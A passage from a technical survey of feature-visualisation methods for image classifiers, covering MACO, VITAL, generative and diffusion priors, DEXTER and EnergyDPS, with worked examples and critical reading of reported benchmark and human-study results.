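4. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every pixel, cut out a random part of the image, on average a quarter of it, and resize this crop.
5. Run the crop through the network, read off the target, and follow the gradient back to the phases.
6. Update the phases with NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1. Repeat from step 3 for 256 rounds in all.

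MACO optimises half as many numbers as the 2017 recipe and has no penalty strength to tune. Its only random alterations to the image are the noise and the crop, whereas Fel and colleagues used ten alterations from the Lucid library when they ran the 2017 recipe for comparison.

The constraint excludes some natural images. A close-up of a zebra has unusually strong waves at the spacing of its stripes, and a clear sky has hardly any fine detail. MACO can reproduce neither, because it gives the waves in every image the same average strengths. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal certain features, including spurious ones that a network has learned.

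### Transparency maps

Because the magnitudes are fixed, every wave has to appear somewhere in the picture, even if the target does not respond to it. Optimised images often contain repeated or unimportant material anyway. Fel and colleagues therefore fade out the parts that mattered least during optimisation.

The information they need for this is free. To compute the gradient with respect to the phases, the program multiplies the gradient with respect to the pixels by the rate at which each pixel changes with each phase:

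∂a/∂φ = (∂a/∂x)(∂x/∂φ)

At every optimisation step, MACO computes ∂a/∂x, the gradient of the activation with respect to the image's pixels. It stores these gradients, averages them at the end, and makes regions where the average is low transparent. This resembles SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages gradients over noisy copies of a photograph.

A transparency map makes an image easier to read, but it hides parts of the image that were present when the network responded, so the visible part may not activate the target by itself. One could test this by running the faded image through the network again, with the hidden regions replaced by a plain colour.

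### How much MACO improved the images

Fel and colleagues applied MACO to a ViT, to FlexiViT (a transformer that can use patches of different sizes) and to a convolutional ResNet. They produced images for class outputs and channels at several depths of the transformers, and observed that the images became more abstract as the networks became more complex.

They scored images for 500 classes in three ways. A plausibility score measured how far each image lay from real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compared the whole set of synthetic images with a set of photographs, using the last layer of another network, Inception v3. The third measure was how often six other classifiers recognised the intended class. Each pair of figures in the table below gives the result for MACO first and the 2017 recipe second. The last column averages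 the six classifiers.

| Network | Distance from real images of the class (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Recognised by other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

Recognition by other classifiers is the most useful score, as it was in the tests of Plug-In Inversion. The other two scores measure resemblance to photographs, which helps MACO because it takes its magnitudes from photographs. Even so, its FID is only slightly better.

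The fixed magnitudes account for only part of the improvement. Without the crop, the noise and the transparency map, MACO's FID on FlexiViT was 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 for the 2017 coordinates without any alterations. MACO was slightly ahead on plausibility. Restoring only the noise lowered MACO's FID to 299.2, and adding the crop lowered it to 208.1. The constraint therefore seems to help mainly in combination with the random crops.

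The same experiment showed that natural-looking images produce a lower class logit. The logit averaged 11.7 for MACO without alterations and 5.1 for the full method.

Fel and colleagues also ran a version of the 2021 occlusion test by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, using class outputs. In a pilot study, people who saw no reference images were right 83 per cent of the time, because the square meant to leave the activation high often covered only the background. Fel and colleagues therefore moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

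The analysis covered answers from 174 people about 19 classes in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Participants who saw images made with the 2017 recipe did not do significantly better than those who saw none. MACO images without transparency multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no images, and by about 1.9 compared with the 2017 recipe. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 would raise a success rate of 60 per cent without images to 79 per cent. Transparency maps made no significant difference.

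The ViT was the hardest of the three networks to predict. The researchers' statistical model assumed that each kind of image helped equally with all three networks. It fitted barely better than a model without that assumption, so the size of the benefit for the ViT alone is uncertain. Every unit was a class output with a familiar name, so a participant who recognised a peacock in the MACO image could answer from general knowledge of peacocks. No group saw photographs as references, so the study cannot show whether MACO images help as much as photographs.

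Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, found a difficulty with transformers that MACO does not solve. They identified the six neurons in a classifier's final feature vector that contributed most to its prediction for a photograph, and used MACO to maximise their sum. ResNet-50 gave the resulting image the same class as the photograph in 92 per cent of cases, but a ViT did so in only 11 per cent. When they instead maximised features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the same vector, the ViT's figure rose to 99 per cent. They used MACO in both cases, so the failure came largely from the choice of target. This agrees with Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that single entries of a ViT's narrow vectors often give unreadable images.

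### Matching activations instead of maximising them

MACO prevents fine noise from growing but still rewards repetition, because adding another copy of a feature, such as a dog's ear, usually raises the activation further. Its crops probably make this worse. Each crop shows the network only about a quarter of the picture, so the image scores best if every quarter activates the target.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than maximising any activation. For a class, it uses 50 random training photographs of that class as references. For a neuron inside the network, it cuts the training photographs into patches and uses the 50 that activate the neuron most, taking at most one from each photograph.

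The program compares the distributions with a technique from style transfer called sort-matching. Suppose that one channel has outputs of (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) at three positions in the synthetic image and (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) in a reference image. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Sort both sets of outputs, which gives 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, 0.3, 0.8.
2. Pair them by rank, so that 0.1 goes with 0.2, 0.5 with 0.3, and 0.9 with 0.8.
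3. Put the reference values in the order of the synthetic image. The values to aim for are then (0.8, 0.2, 0.3).
4. Average the squared differences. The loss is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3 = 0.02.
5. Follow the gradient of this loss back to the pixels. Here it lowers the outputs at the first and third positions and raises the output at the second.

With several reference images, the program sorts each image's outputs before averaging them rank by rank. If two images had outputs of (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), the averages would be 0.15, 0.35 and 0.7. Averaging by position would give 0.4, 0.45 and 0.35, which flattens the peak that both images contain. Sorting preserves the peak even when the object appears in a different place in each image.

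Sort-matching also discourages repetition. If a channel detects dogs' heads and a typical photograph contains one head, the reference outputs at four positions might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). A synthetic image with a head, and an output of 0.8, at every position would have a loss of about 0.37. Activation maximisation would score that image higher than one with a single head.

A weakness is that the loss treats each channel separately. It measures whether the image has the right amounts of fur and eyes, but not directly whether the eyes are in the fur. Matching deeper layers helps, since their channels respond to larger combinations of features, but Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that their images can lose local detail and have unrealistic structure, as in their example of a Persian cat.

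The program sums the losses from several layers, adds small penalties on total variation and squared length, and shifts the image at random in every round. On ResNet50, matching only early layers mainly reproduced colours and textures, while later layers added shapes and more fine noise.

Unlike DeepInversion, VITAL works on ViTs, because it computes its statistics from the reference images. It needs some adjustment for each network. For example, the last matched layer has a weight of 100 in DenseNet121 but 0.1 in ViT-L/32, a large ViT with patches 32 pixels wide.

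### Counting only the activity that matters to a neuron

Reference images contain things that have nothing to do with the target. Patches that excite a neuron for animals' ears may also show grass, so matching all their activity would put grass in the picture. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply every activation by a relevance score before sorting. They compute these scores with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the target neuron's output back through the network, dividing it among the units that contributed to it.

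Suppose an ear neuron gives a weight of 2 to an ear channel and 0 to a grass channel. In one patch, the ear channel outputs 0.6 and the grass channel outputs 0.9, so the neuron outputs 1.2. The simplest form of LRP assigns all of that output to the ear channel as relevance. Multiplying each channel's activation by its relevance gives 0.72 for the ear channel and 0 for the grass channel, so the image is no longer optimised to reproduce the grass.

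In class visualisations, relevance weighting can also remove parts of the object. The weighted image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, concentrated on the cap and its colour, although people would also expect to see the stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between making images easy to understand and keeping them faithful to the network's reasoning. They left relevance weighting out of their main class images.

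VITAL used relevance weighting only on ResNet50 and left its extension to transformers for future work. One candidate for this extension is AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention layers. Wróbel and colleagues show an example in which AttnLRP's relevance maps for a transformer highlighted different features after they rotated a photograph by 5 degrees or shifted it by 20 pixels. If relevance scores are this unstable, VITAL's target values could change every time the program shifts the image. Wróbel and colleagues propose a more stable attribution method that averages over small movements and noise, but they did not test it in feature visualisation.

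### The comparison on ViT-L/16

*VITAL* compares methods on ViT-L/16. Görgün and colleagues made three images per ImageNet class with each method and classified them with the same network. They also tested whether a CLIP model would match each image to a caption naming its class. The supplement adds results for Plug-In Inversion.

| Images | ViT-L/16 assigns the intended class | CLIP ranks it first | CLIP ranks it in the top five |
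|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier coordinates | 25.30% | 1.67% | 5.13% |
| MACO | 44.33% | 3.93% | 10.57% |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100.00% | 15.70% | 32.73% |
| VITAL | 99.80% | 68.17% | 92.80% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 64.78% | 89.31% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images slightly more often than single photographs. VITAL combines features from 50 photographs of a class, so its images may be more typical of the class than any one photograph, without looking more real. On ViT-L/32, VITAL scored 89.60 per cent with the network itself and 55.97 per cent with CLIP. Its images for scorpion and water snake did not clearly show either animal.

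The results for the two weakest methods need some caution. The "2017" images combined the recipe's Fourier coordinates with MACO's noise and crops instead of using the full recipe. For both methods, the network received only crops during optimisation but the whole picture in the test. The network's accuracy is also a poor measure of legibility. On ResNet50, enlarging MACO's images from 224 to 1,024 pixels lowered accuracy from 29.43 to 2.10 per cent, although Görgün and colleagues found the larger images easier to read.

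MACO had also done much better in tests by its inventors, Fel and colleagues, where each of the six other classifiers recognised between 48 and 84 per cent of its images for a ViT. The teams used different ViTs, image sizes and judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show how much the result can depend on the set-up.

### People's judgements of VITAL

Görgün and colleagues recruited 58 volunteers for a study in three parts. In the first two, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures represented a named class, and how well pictures for inner neurons matched images that strongly activated those neurons. In the last part, they saw a picture without the class name and described it in a word or short phrase. A language model scored how close their descriptions were to the class name.

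VITAL did best in all three parts. In the naming task, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 above those of MACO and DeepInversion, and its 5th percentile was just below 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods. The naming task gives the best evidence that people can recognise what VITAL's pictures show, because participants had no label to guide them. The ratings for inner neurons are weaker evidence, because participants judged how closely the pictures resembled strongly activating images, and VITAL optimises for that resemblance. The class results must come from a convolutional network, because DeepInversion does not work on ViTs.

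A smaller study with 42 people used the occlusion task on ResNet50. For nine inner neurons, participants were right in 95 per cent of trials with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the Fourier method. For four classes, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100 per cent. Scores this high leave little room for differences between the methods. They are also hard to interpret because the study had no control group that saw no reference images, and such a group had reached 83 per cent in the pilot study for MACO.

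VITAL took about 40 seconds to produce a class image, including the time to process the reference photographs. MACO took 23 to 28 seconds and DeepInversion one to three minutes. VITAL took two to three minutes to produce an image for an inner neuron, partly because of the relevance scores.

### What VITAL takes from its reference images

VITAL's main class images do not depend on how the output layer computes the class score, because the loss compares activations only in earlier layers and has no term for the score. Suppose two classifiers share all these earlier layers but compute the "zebra" score differently, one from stripes and the other from grass. Given the same reference photographs and the same random choices, VITAL would produce the same zebra image for both. Activation maximisation could show the difference, because it would follow the gradient of the zebra score, which differs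 between the two classifiers.

These images are therefore closer to inversion than to activation maximisation. They show what the matched layers record about a typical group of zebra photographs. A missing or distorted feature is informative, but a feature's presence doesn't show that the classifier uses it to recognise zebras. The weighted image of the agaric is better evidence of what the classifier uses, because LRP starts from the class output.

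Görgün and colleagues tested how much the reference images matter by adding photographs from other classes to the set for ResNet50.

| Reference images | ResNet50 assigns the intended class | CLIP ranks it first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 training photographs of the class | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| Test photographs of the class | 99.27% | 61.63% |
| 5 unrelated photographs added | 99.97% | 61.03% |
| 10 unrelated photographs added | 99.83% | 56.20% |
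| 20 unrelated photographs added | 99.93% | 47.30% |

The result for test photographs shows that VITAL doesn't need images the network saw in training. The unrelated photographs made the pictures much harder for CLIP to recognise, even though the network and the class had not changed, so the pictures are legible partly because of the references. ResNet50's own accuracy stayed near 100 per cent throughout and did not reflect the deterioration.

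That accuracy is also largely built into the method, because an image that reproduces the late activations of tiger photographs will usually receive similar class scores. For one tiger image from VITAL, ResNet50 gave a probability of 86.1 per cent to "tiger" and 13.8 per cent to "tiger cat", almost exactly the probabilities it gave for real tigers. Görgün and colleagues recognise that FID favours VITAL for a similar reason, since it compares the distributions of activations in a late layer. VITAL would also have an advantage in the check by Geirhos and colleagues, which tests whether synthetic images and photographs activate similar units. Passing that check would be less informative for VITAL because it optimises the same kind of resemblance.

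CLIP's judgements and the free descriptions are more independent, but they establish only that the pictures are recognisable, which could be due to the reference photographs rather than the network. One could test what the network contributes by keeping the photographs and changing the network, for example by scrambling its weights or training it to recognise a class from a known shortcut such as a watermark. If the pictures stayed much the same, most of their content would have come from the photographs.

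The results for inner neurons are more encouraging, because relevance weighting links the loss to the neuron being visualised. Görgün and colleagues measured how strongly each of 90 neurons in ResNet50 responded to synthetic images and to the 50 photographs that activated it most. On average, a VITAL image activated the neuron more strongly than one of these photographs in about 56 per cent of comparisons, compared with 26 per cent for a MACO image and 31 per cent for an image from the Fourier method. VITAL therefore activated the neurons more than two methods that explicitly maximise activation, at least when the network was given the whole image.

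The reference patches can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. For each of several ResNet50 channels, Görgün and colleagues sorted 1,000 patches into groups and made one image per group. The images for channel 485, for instance, showed a burrito and a dog's body. As in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, this method can reveal only meanings that the collection contains.

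## Generative models as the source of realism, 2016–2026

VITAL takes its realism from a few dozen reference photographs. Another approach is to train a generative model on a large collection of photographs and then search only among the images it can produce. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed this for activation maximisation in 2016. Their method made the images much more natural, but it also made it unclear how much of each image comes from the generative model.

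### Searching through a generator's codes

The 2016 method, described in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The researchers trained the generator to reverse part of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. CaffeNet converts an image x into 4,096 activations in a fully connected layer, written E(x), and training adjusted the generator G until G(E(x)) was close to x. To make the output more realistic, the researchers added an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones and the generator learns to make this harder.

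With the generator fixed, the problem becomes

h* = argmax a(G(h)) − R(h)

where h is the code and a is the target. The search has four steps:

1. Choose a starting code and generate the image G(h).
2. Run the image through the network under study and read off the target.
3. Follow the gradient back through this network to the pixels, and then through the generator to the code.
4. Update the code, with a small penalty on its squared length, clip its values and return to step 2.

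CaffeNet's input images have 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers, while the generator's input code has only 4,096. Each number in the code therefore changes many pixels together, which suppresses fine noise. Suppose the generator always gives two neighbouring pixels the same value, h. It then can't produce a pattern in which they differ, even if that pattern would excite the neuron. A pixel gradient of (1, −1), which would make the pixels differ, becomes 1 − 1 = 0 when it reaches the code, while a gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both, becomes 2.

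Nguyen and colleagues judged the colours and overall structure more natural than in earlier work, though they call this subjective. The images for a given unit varied little and resembled the nine validation photographs that activated it most. Activating a second unit at the same time added some variety. Pairing a bird unit with the unit for aprons, for example, produced a different bird than pairing it with the unit for candles.

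### A prior plus a condition

Plug and Play Generative Networks, a method from 2017, produced more varied images and gave activation maximisation a probabilistic interpretation. It starts from the joint probability of an image x and a class y:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The prior p(x) is the probability of the image itself, whatever it shows. The condition p(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor contributes its own term to the update:

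x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term makes the image more typical of the class, and the ε₂ term makes it more realistic. The noise, with standard deviation ε₃, makes the search produce a range of images instead of settling on one. In practice, the search again changes a code. A denoising autoencoder trained on codes supplies the prior, because its correction to a code points towards more probable codes.

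If the steps are small and ε₃² = 2ε₂, the images follow a distribution proportional to p(x) p(y|x)^(ε₁/ε₂), by a standard result about such random walks. The ratio ε₁/ε₂ sets the classifier's weight relative to the prior. Older methods fit the same formula with the noise removed and log p(x) replaced by a hand-made penalty. A total-variation penalty, for instance, amounts to assuming that smooth images are more probable.

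### How the prior can supply the content

The formula also shows how a realistic image can mislead. Suppose a neuron detects orange and black stripes. The prior gives a probability of 1 per cent to pictures of tigers and 0.01 per cent to pictures of striped cloth, and both excite the neuron equally. Conditioning on the neuron's activation multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so tigers remain 100 times as likely as cloth. A researcher who sees one tiger after another will probably conclude that the neuron detects tigers, even though everything except the stripes came from the prior.

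This undermines the main argument for computing images, which is that they separate causes from coincidences. The problem affects the 2016 method less than its 2017 successor. The 2016 method penalises the code only weakly, so the generator mainly limits which images the search can reach, whereas the 2017 prior also favours the more common images among them.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the generator as a general "painter" that can depict whatever the network has learned, recognisable or not. This is reasonable if the generator can draw stripes without a tiger, but the examples in their survey can't establish that it can. The generator learned to invert CaffeNet's activations, and both networks learned from ImageNet. If a generated image resembles the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, the unit may be selective for such scenes, or the generator may be reproducing scenes like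 those it was trained on.

### From codes to words

Later methods replaced the generator with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It produces an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take a written prompt, which steers the process towards the scene it describes.

DiffExplainer, which Pennisi and colleagues introduced in 2024, optimises the vectors that represent the prompt. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, point out that such a "soft prompt" is hard to interpret, since its vectors need not correspond to any words. DEXTER instead searches for actual words:

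1. Take a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and put a trainable vector of 768 numbers in front of it.
2. Give both to BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. The vector influences which words it predicts.
3. Choose one word for each blank with the Gumbel-softmax, an operation that makes a definite choice but still lets a gradient through.
4. Generate an image from the completed sentence with Stable Diffusion.
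5. Run the image through the classifier and read off the logarithm of the class's probability, or the activation of an inner neuron.
6. Follow the gradient back through all these networks and update the vector, leaving everything else fixed.

The gradient was often too weak to guide the search by the time it reached the vector, so the program also records the word that has given the best average result for each blank and trains the vector so that BERT predicts that word. A language model can then use captions of the images to write a report on what the classifier responds to.

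Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes with RobustResNet50, a variant of the ResNet-50 classifier. People had judged the five most important features in the classifier's second-to-last layer to be all incidental to the object in 15 of the classes, and all part of the object in the other 15. The table gives the share of 100 generated images that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

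| Prompt | Incidental features | Features of the object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1% | 86.4% | 64.7% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% | 59.9% |
| Captions of DiffExplainer's images | 33.2% | 47.7% | 39.8% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% | 75.4% |

Prompting Stable Diffusion with the class name alone worked almost as well as DEXTER for classes whose important features belonged to the object. Stable Diffusion can generate a convincing tiger without the classifier, so such an image is little evidence of what the classifier has learned. DEXTER did better on classes with incidental features, where its search found words that the class name does not imply. Without the stored words, DEXTER's average fell to 11.8 per cent, so the classifier's gradient was not enough by itself to find good prompts.

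### What DEXTER's quality scores measure

DEXTER also did best in a comparison of image quality with earlier activation maximisation. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Method | CLIP-IQA | Semantic CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues, 2015 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| The 2016 generator method | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| DEXTER | 0.94 | 0.96 |

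CLIP-IQA is the probability, according to CLIP, that an image matches the caption "Good photo" rather than "Bad photo". The semantic version adds the class name to both captions, so it still mainly contrasts good with bad. Neither score measures how strongly the image excites the target, or whether the classifier uses what the image shows. An ordinary photograph would probably score well on both. The 2016 generator scored lower than Mahendran and Vedaldi's hand-made penalties, so a learned prior doesn't guarantee a high score.

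A study with 100 people is more informative, because it compared the images with the classifier's behaviour. Participants saw a photograph with a heat map of the region that activated an internal feature, next to a generated image, and said what the two had in common. They more often named meaning or context for DEXTER, and shape, texture or colour for DiffExplainer, so words evidently convey objects and scenes better than textures. Participants also answered "none" less often for DEXTER's images.

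Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether the language or image model was biasing the results by starting the search with misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". On average, 76.8 per cent of the images were classified correctly, compared with 75.4 per cent normally, so the search can recover from misleading starting words. But the test used the same Stable Diffusion model throughout, so it can't show how much that model's training affects the result.

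In another test, the researchers added the most prominent visual cue from each class report to a prompt containing the class name. The average rose from 64.7 to 81.1 per cent. Twenty classes improved, seven were already at 100 per cent and three got worse. "Miniskirt" rose by 81 percentage points, whereas "rifle" fell by 17 after they added people in dark clothing. This is good evidence that most of the cues matter to the classifier, at least in images from Stable Diffusion.

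### Tilting the distribution of images

Both prompt methods search for descriptions that lead to high activation. An alternative is to work out how natural images would be distributed if their average activation had to be higher. An example with a single number in place of an image shows the difference.

Suppose that x follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the neuron's activation is x itself. Maximising x alone has no finite answer. But multiplying the normal density by exp(λx), which gives more weight to larger values, leads to

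exp(−x²/2) · exp(λx) = exp(λ²/2) · exp(−(x − λ)²/2)

The first factor on the right is a constant, so the result is a normal distribution centred at λ, still with standard deviation 1. With λ = 2, the average activation is 2 and most samples lie between 0 and 4.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same example, with β for λ, and propose this kind of tilting as a general principle. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation. The explanation is the distribution q that solves

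minimise KL(q‖p), subject to an average activation under q of at least m

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as q departs from p. If natural images do not already reach the average m, the solution is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

where Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is set so that the average activation equals m. To see why nothing does better, substitute this formula into the divergence. For any other q,

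KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β · (average activation under q) − log Z(β)

Because the first term is never negative and the average activation is at least m, the total is at least βm − log Z(β), which equals the divergence of q_β. The solution has the same form as the distribution used in Plug and Play Generative Networks, with log p(y|x) as the activation and β = ε₁/ε₂.

### Bias in top examples and in regularised optimisation

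Collecting dataset examples corresponds to a stricter condition, that every image must exceed an activation threshold. The solution keeps the natural images above the threshold in their original proportions and discards the rest. In the one-number case, a threshold of about 1.57 gives the same average activation as tilting with λ = 2, which makes the two methods easy to compare.

| | Threshold at 1.57 | Tilt with λ = 2 |
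|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 2 | 2 |
| KL divergence from the prior | 2.85 | 2 |
| Of the samples above 1.57, share within 0.1 of it | 18% | 6% |
| Probability that shifts if the average has to rise to 2.1 | 21% | 4% |

The rows of this table correspond to three faults that Zhou and colleagues find in thresholds. The distribution moves further from natural images than necessary, the selected images cluster just above the cut-off, and a small change in the cut-off replaces many of them. Tilting a finite collection by giving each photograph a weight of exp(βs) creates another problem, because a large β puts nearly all the weight on the photograph with the highest activation.

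For any prior and any activation, the tilted distribution has, by definition, the smallest divergence of all distributions with the same average activation, including the thresholded distribution. Zhou and colleagues treat a small divergence as interpretability, but only experiments can show whether people understand a feature better from such images.

The criticism of regularised optimisation has two parts. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so the regulariser acts as a prior, which may differ greatly from the distribution of real images. The peak may also be unlike typical samples. For example, in images of pure noise, suppose 100 pixels vary independently around mid-grey, each with standard deviation 1. The most probable image is plain grey, but samples typically lie at a distance of about 10 from it. A bound in the paper shows that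 fewer than one in a million lie within a distance of 5.

Two experiments with points on a plane instead of images agreed with the theory. However, the regulariser in the optimisation test rewarded points for being higher up, which was unrelated to their natural distribution. This made a poor result almost inevitable, so the test provides little evidence about carefully designed constraints such as MACO's.

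### EnergyDPS

To draw images from the tilted distribution, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as the prior, without text prompts. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, adapts an existing technique called diffusion posterior sampling:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Let the diffusion model predict the finished, noise-free image from the current noisy one.
3. Take the model's usual step towards a slightly less noisy image.
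4. Run the predicted finished image through the network under study, and follow the gradient of the activation back to the noisy image.
5. Add a multiple of this gradient, scaled by β, to the result of step 3. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

The paper proves that an ideal version of this process samples exactly from q_β. The ideal correction depends on how strongly all the possible finished images would activate the feature, on average, and nobody can compute this for a real network. EnergyDPS uses only one predicted image instead. This shortcut gives the exact correction for a standard normal prior and an activation equal to x, but it is an approximation for the nonlinear functions inside a network. Training a network to estimate the correction would be more accurate, but every feature would need its own. In practice, the sampler also departs from the formula by switching the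 guidance off once the activation passes a cap.

### Experiments on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a model they call DINOv3 ResNeXt Large. They visualised features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. They adjusted each method to reach similar activation on 100 random features, then scored image quality with two automatic measures, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people who weren't told which method was used also rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set expressed a shared concept.

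| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 |

EnergyDPS came first on every measure, but one of the four raters accounts for most of its lead over MACO in the ratings. This rater gave MACO 1.02 and EnergyDPS 3.57, while the average difference for the other three was 0.30. The ratings measure whether four images share a clear concept, not whether the feature detects it. Unlike participants in the earlier human tests, the raters did not have to predict the feature's response to new photographs.

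The MACO results need particular caution because the baseline is described as optimising pixels, whereas MACO optimises phases, so it may not be the same method. EnergyDPS's advantage in QualiCLIP was large in layer 5 (0.72 against 0.44) but had almost vanished by layer 25 (0.43 for both).

Prompts worked poorly for these inner features. For one feature that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to an information bottleneck, because a prompt can only produce images that words, or vectors in place of words, can specify. This is plausible, though DEXTER's difficulties with weak gradients could also have contributed.

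Sampling images at several levels of activation can reveal patterns that are missing from the images that activate a feature most. Images that moderately activated one feature showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, while those that activated it most showed a tennis ball. Each EnergyDPS image took 96 seconds, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Searching ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, but a single search can record the activations of every feature, so the time per feature can be much lower.

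These results add little to what is known about transformers. The DINOv3 model appears to be convolutional, judging from its name and the shape of its activations, and the survey demonstrates the 2016 and 2017 methods on CaffeNet. DEXTER's main tests also used convolutional networks. Carnemolla and colleagues applied it to a ViT only to compare possible biases in four ImageNet classifiers. The DiffExplainer results in both papers' main comparisons come from convolutional networks. All these methods need only a gradient from the network, so they should work on transformers in principle.

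### What happens when the prior changes

The most direct test of the objection to learned priors is to change the generative model and keep the network being visualised the same. Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while the NRQM score barely changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the images, and that an explanation always depends on the chosen prior.

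The same results raise doubts about the scores. A model trained only on faces still beat MACO on both measures for 100 randomly chosen features. Most of those features probably had nothing to do with faces, so the scores seem to reward a natural appearance even when the prior is a poor match for the feature.

Another of their experiments is stronger evidence for the objection, although they designed it to show the danger of guiding images with text. They added a term f(x) that rewarded similarity to a written description of a shark, so that the distribution became proportional to

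p(x) exp(ηf(x)) exp(βs(x))

where η sets the strength of the new term. The feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18, but the content of the images changed greatly as the text score rose. The first two factors together amount to a new prior. Images can therefore excite a feature almost equally while showing very different things, and the prior helps determine which of them a researcher sees.

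Guidance from the network changes what the generator produces. For one feature, unguided images had an average activation near zero. As guidance raised the average to 6, 10 and 16, the images moved steadily further from the unguided ones, according to a standard measure of distance between sets of images. These measurements don't show which parts of the images the feature requires.

Zhou and colleagues defend natural images as a reference because people can interpret them and the network was built to process them. They also acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. For example, a generative model that produces only realistic pictures could not generate the fooling images of 2014, however strongly a classifier responded to them.

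## Visualising learned directions instead of single neurons, 2024–2026

A generative model can make an image look more natural, but it can't separate the different concepts that a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the image will still show a cat, a car or a mixture of the two. From 2024, several researchers kept the existing methods of making images but maximised activation along learned directions instead of the activation of single neurons.

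They started from the superposition hypothesis in *Zoom In*, that a layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A layer with n neurons can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) point out in *Probing the Probes*. With 768 neurons, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular. A feature stored along one direction therefore hardly affects a reading along the other. These small errors add up when many features are active, so the scheme works only if few are active at a time.

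Ghiasi and colleagues got unreadable images when they visualised single entries of a ViT's keys, queries and values, which is another reason to look for directions in transformers.

### Maximising a direction

Let h(x) be a layer's activations for the image x, and v the direction. The simplest target is the dot product:

a(x) = h(x)·v

The main alternative is the cosine similarity:

a(x) = h(x)·v / (‖h(x)‖ ‖v‖)

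In the earlier example of superposition, a car activated only unit A, a dog only unit B, and a boat both, so the direction for boats is (1, 1). An ordinary boat produces activations of (1, 1), whose dot product with this direction is 2. A very prominent car that produces (3, 0) has a dot product of 3, so the car scores higher than the boat. Cosine similarity gives the boat the higher score, 1 compared with 0.71 for the car.

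The dot product increases with activity along v, whatever else is active. The cosine is highest when the activations are in the right proportions, however weak they are, so a boat faint enough to produce (0.01, 0.01) also scores 1.

The gradients differ accordingly. If v has length 1, the gradient of the dot product with respect to h is v itself, while the gradient of the cosine c is

(v − c·h/‖h‖) / ‖h‖

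For the prominent car at (3, 0), the dot product's gradient is (0.71, 0.71), so following it makes the car even more prominent. The cosine's gradient is (0, 0.24), which raises only the missing unit, B. The activation atlases had combined both measures to get strong activity in roughly the right direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

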